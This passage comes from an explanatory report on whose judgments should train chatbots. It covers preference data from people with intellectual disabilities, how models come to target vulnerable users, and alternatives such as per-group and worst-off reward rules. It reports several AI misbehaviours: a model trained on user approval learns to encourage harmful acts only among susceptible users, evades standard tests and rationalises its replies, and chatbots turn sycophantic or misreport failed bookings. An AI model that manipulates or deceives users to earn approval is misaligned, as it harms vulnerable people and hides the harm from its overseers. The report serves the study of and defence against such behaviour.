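| Similarity in meaning to a professional's simplification (maximum 1) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| New pairs on which the model favoured the text its group chose | – | 49% | 61% |
| Comparisons in which its group preferred the newly trained model's text | – | 44% | 57% |

Both kinds of training lowered the reading difficulty score, and training on the experts' choices lowered it most. But the formula counts only long words and long sentences, so a model could lower the score by dropping the words "unless you are pregnant" from a medicine leaflet. The fall in similarity suggests that the models did lose or change some meaning, whichever group supplied the choices.

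The models trained on disabled people's choices predicted new choices no better than chance. These models could not have done very well, because the participants' self-agreement implies that the participants guessed on about three-quarters of the pairs. Even a model that predicted their real preferences perfectly would have matched only about 63% of their answers. The equivalent maximum for the experts is about 88%, so the models trained on experts' choices also failed to learn most of what they could have.

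People with intellectual disabilities barely agreed with each other, with alphas between −0.02 and 0.02, compared with 0.25 to 0.54 for the experts. That much guessing would hide any preference the group shared, so these figures can't show whether it had one.

In the human evaluation, the four most self-consistent participants with intellectual disabilities compared texts that three models wrote before and after training on their group's choices, with 50 pairs per model. They chose the text written after training 262 times out of 600. Three of the four chose the earlier texts more often, and one split almost evenly. None of the three models was preferred significantly more often after training. Three of the four experts preferred the models trained on experts' choices, but across all four, only one of those models was preferred significantly more often after training.

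Training on these people's choices made the texts slightly worse for them. But the result also suggests that their judgments contain information, because two of the four chose the earlier model's text about 61% of the time, which is unlikely to be chance. The texts from before and after training may have differed more obviously than the pairs they struggled with during data collection. If so, a developer would learn more from a few pairs with obvious differences than from thousands with subtle ones.

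Gao and colleagues also trained models on the choices of only the most self-consistent participants. Prediction accuracy rose for two of the three models, to 61% and 58%, though the models were tested on the same people's answers, which are easier to predict. No one asked the participants whether they liked the texts these models wrote.

Experts' choices could not replace the group's either. Models trained on experts' choices correctly predicted the choices of the four most consistent participants only about half the time. These four guessed less than the others, so the models could have scored around 70% if the experts had shared their tastes.

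The researchers suggest asking about one text at a time, but this would need a different training method, such as KTO, which they had not tried. The difficulties they found concern readability, not harm, but similar ones would probably arise if the same people compared replies for safety. We can infer little from these difficulties about blind adults or retired doctors, who may answer quite consistently.

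### When a user's approval becomes the reward

These participants had almost no useful influence on the models. Vulnerable people can also have the wrong kind of influence, when a company trains on what pleases them as they use its product.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model over several rounds to earn the equivalent of a thumbs-up. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they approved when the chatbot encouraged them to do it, while the rest approved of sensible advice.

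The trained model learned to distinguish gameable users from others. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it encouraged them and behaved well with almost everyone else. The researchers had described the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when they removed that description and left other clues.

To see why such a small group matters, suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sensible advice 10% of the time, and everyone else does the reverse.

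| The model's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 88.4% |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 90.0% |

If the model can't tell users apart, the majority's feedback protects the gameable minority, because encouraging everyone would lose far more approval than it gained. But a model that can tell them apart can target gameable users without losing approval from anyone else. The developer then sees approval rise by 1.6 points and has no obvious reason to worry.

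Ordinary safeguards helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot's attempts to book a ticket failed, the chatbot trained on filtered data learned to talk people out of travelling, instead of claiming that the booking had succeeded as it did without the filter.

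Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Those tests didn't contain the clues that set off the behaviour. When the researchers let models trained in the therapy setting write out their reasoning, the models nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. A reviewer who read only the reasoning might therefore also have missed the problem.

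The researchers built the susceptibility into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would respond this way. They also didn't simulate children, older adults or disabled people specifically. But real users often mention their age, loneliness or memory problems, and a model could learn from these details.

Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection disappears when annotators chat with the model themselves, as red-teamers do.

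### Evidence from real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

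The model did well in formal tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The episode shows that approval can mislead a developer about users in general, but OpenAI published no results for any vulnerable group, so we don't know whether approval is more misleading when the users are children or lonely people.

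Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a reward more directly at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied its weight. At the highest weight, the rate of hearts in the live product rose by 28%.

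Training the chatbot to earn more hearts from users lowered its helpfulness and safety scores. Giving hearts a lower weight in training still raised them by 9.7%, and Han and colleagues consider the loss in the other scores small at that weight. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused them. When the researchers gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

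Users reacted with a heart to about one message in a thousand, often in conversations about bonding with the AI. People who treat the chatbot as a companion may therefore supply a large share of this reward. Meta did not break the results down by age, loneliness or disability.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used AI tools to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case, a risk of seriously distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk of distortion was higher where such signs appeared.

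In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so replacing users' ratings with an ordinary reward model would not reliably prevent risky replies from being rewarded.

In some of the conversations, users asked Claude to write their personal messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But a person whose disability makes writing difficult might want exactly this help and feel that the result expresses them well, and the transcript could look much the same. The study did not identify users by age or disability, and it mostly measured the potential for harm, since a single conversation seldom shows what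 happened next.

### When approval is the wrong target

Approval is a reasonable target when users can quickly tell whether a reply worked. A blind person who follows reply B and reaches the button knows the instructions were right. Users are also good judges of whether a chatbot's tone annoys them.

Approval is a poor target when users can't check the answer, as with the failed booking, or when the harm comes later, as it may for lonely adolescents who prefer a warm chatbot. It is also a poor target when the harm falls on someone else, such as the recipient of a scam email.

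Waiting longer before measuring satisfaction may not help if a company judges satisfaction by whether users come back. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. But a user who has become dependent on a chatbot will also come back. Asking people after a month whether they regret their conversations, or whether they see their friends less, would come closer to measuring harm.

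Disapproval may be more useful than approval. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could treat a thumbs-down from a disabled user as a report of harm, but someone would have to read the conversation to find out what happened, because users also give a thumbs-down to correct refusals and to true answers they dislike.

### Other ways to use these judgments

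One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group. In the online form example, the blind raters' model would score B 2.2 points higher than A, however many sighted raters there were. But the developer still has to decide which model to use when a user says nothing about their sight. Weighting the models' scores by group size gives A a lead of 1.0, the same as pooling.

The developer could ask users which group they belong to or let the chatbot infer it. Gao and colleagues rejected individual profiles for people with intellectual disabilities, arguing that building them is unethical and, in many places, illegal. Williams and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution, because a model can use the information that helps it assist blind users to identify gullible users too. A setting that users control, such as "give me keyboard instructions", would reveal much less about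 them.

The closest trial with disabled people is the German one, which trained a separate model on each group's choices. Meta's three reward models each covered a different goal rather than a different group of people.

Another remedy is to predict the whole spread of judgments instead of a single score. Suppose 9% of raters call the hot-pan reply dangerous. They could be a few people in every group, or nine out of ten blind raters and nobody else. A single score doesn't distinguish these cases, but separate predictions for each group would. Ali and colleagues mention two related methods. Soft labels keep the proportion of raters who gave each answer, so on their own they would still show only the 9%. Jury learning predicts individual annotators' judgments.

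A developer who can predict the spread of answers still has to decide what to do about it. Predicting it also requires enough good answers from each group, and guesses would make a group look divided when its members were only confused. Ghafouri and colleagues advise checking that answers reflect real preferences before personalising a model to them.

A developer could also judge each reply by the group it serves worst. Suppose reply C gives both routes to the button in one slightly longer answer. In the scores below, each group's least-liked reply is set to zero.

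| | Reply A (click) | Reply B (keyboard) | Reply C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted raters | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Blind raters | 0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Average, weighted 90 to 10 | 1.26 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| Lowest group score | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The weighted average picks A, and the worst-off rule picks C, which is only slightly worse than A for sighted people. Ali and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a method of this general kind.

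The rule is difficult to apply because preference data reveal only the differences between one group's scores, so someone has to choose where each group's scale begins before comparing groups. Guessing also shrinks those differences. On the scale in the table, a group that guessed a lot would have low scores for everything and always look worst off, so training would fit the model to that group's weakest and least certain preferences.

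The rule also protects what people prefer rather than what is good for them, so it might give lonely adolescents the warm chatbot they like even if it is bad for them. A minimum standard for harm avoids this. For example, a developer could reject any reply that more than 5% of blind raters, after giving reasons, call physically dangerous, whatever its average score. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a chatbot with predicted distributions or worst-off rules using judgments from children, older adults or disabled people.

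Developers can also keep these evaluators' judgments out of the reward and use them to write tests and rules. This suits small groups because a developer can turn one blind cook's explanation of the hot-pan danger into a criterion, have an AI judge apply it to thousands of replies, and check some of the results with blind cooks.

Researchers have used this approach more than any other with these groups. *DisaBench* turned disabled people's accounts into test prompts, and the Australian youth project plans to turn young people's ideas into principles. Neither has yet shown that a model trained or corrected with the results does less harm.

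Tests would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy only if they had measured it, and OpenAI has since added such tests to its launch process. Detecting the targeted behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment would require more specific tests, with prompts containing the details that real vulnerable users reveal. People who have depended on a chatbot, or who care for someone with dementia, could help write these prompts. A developer should keep some prompts out of training, because a model can learn to pass familiar tests without behaving better elsewhere.
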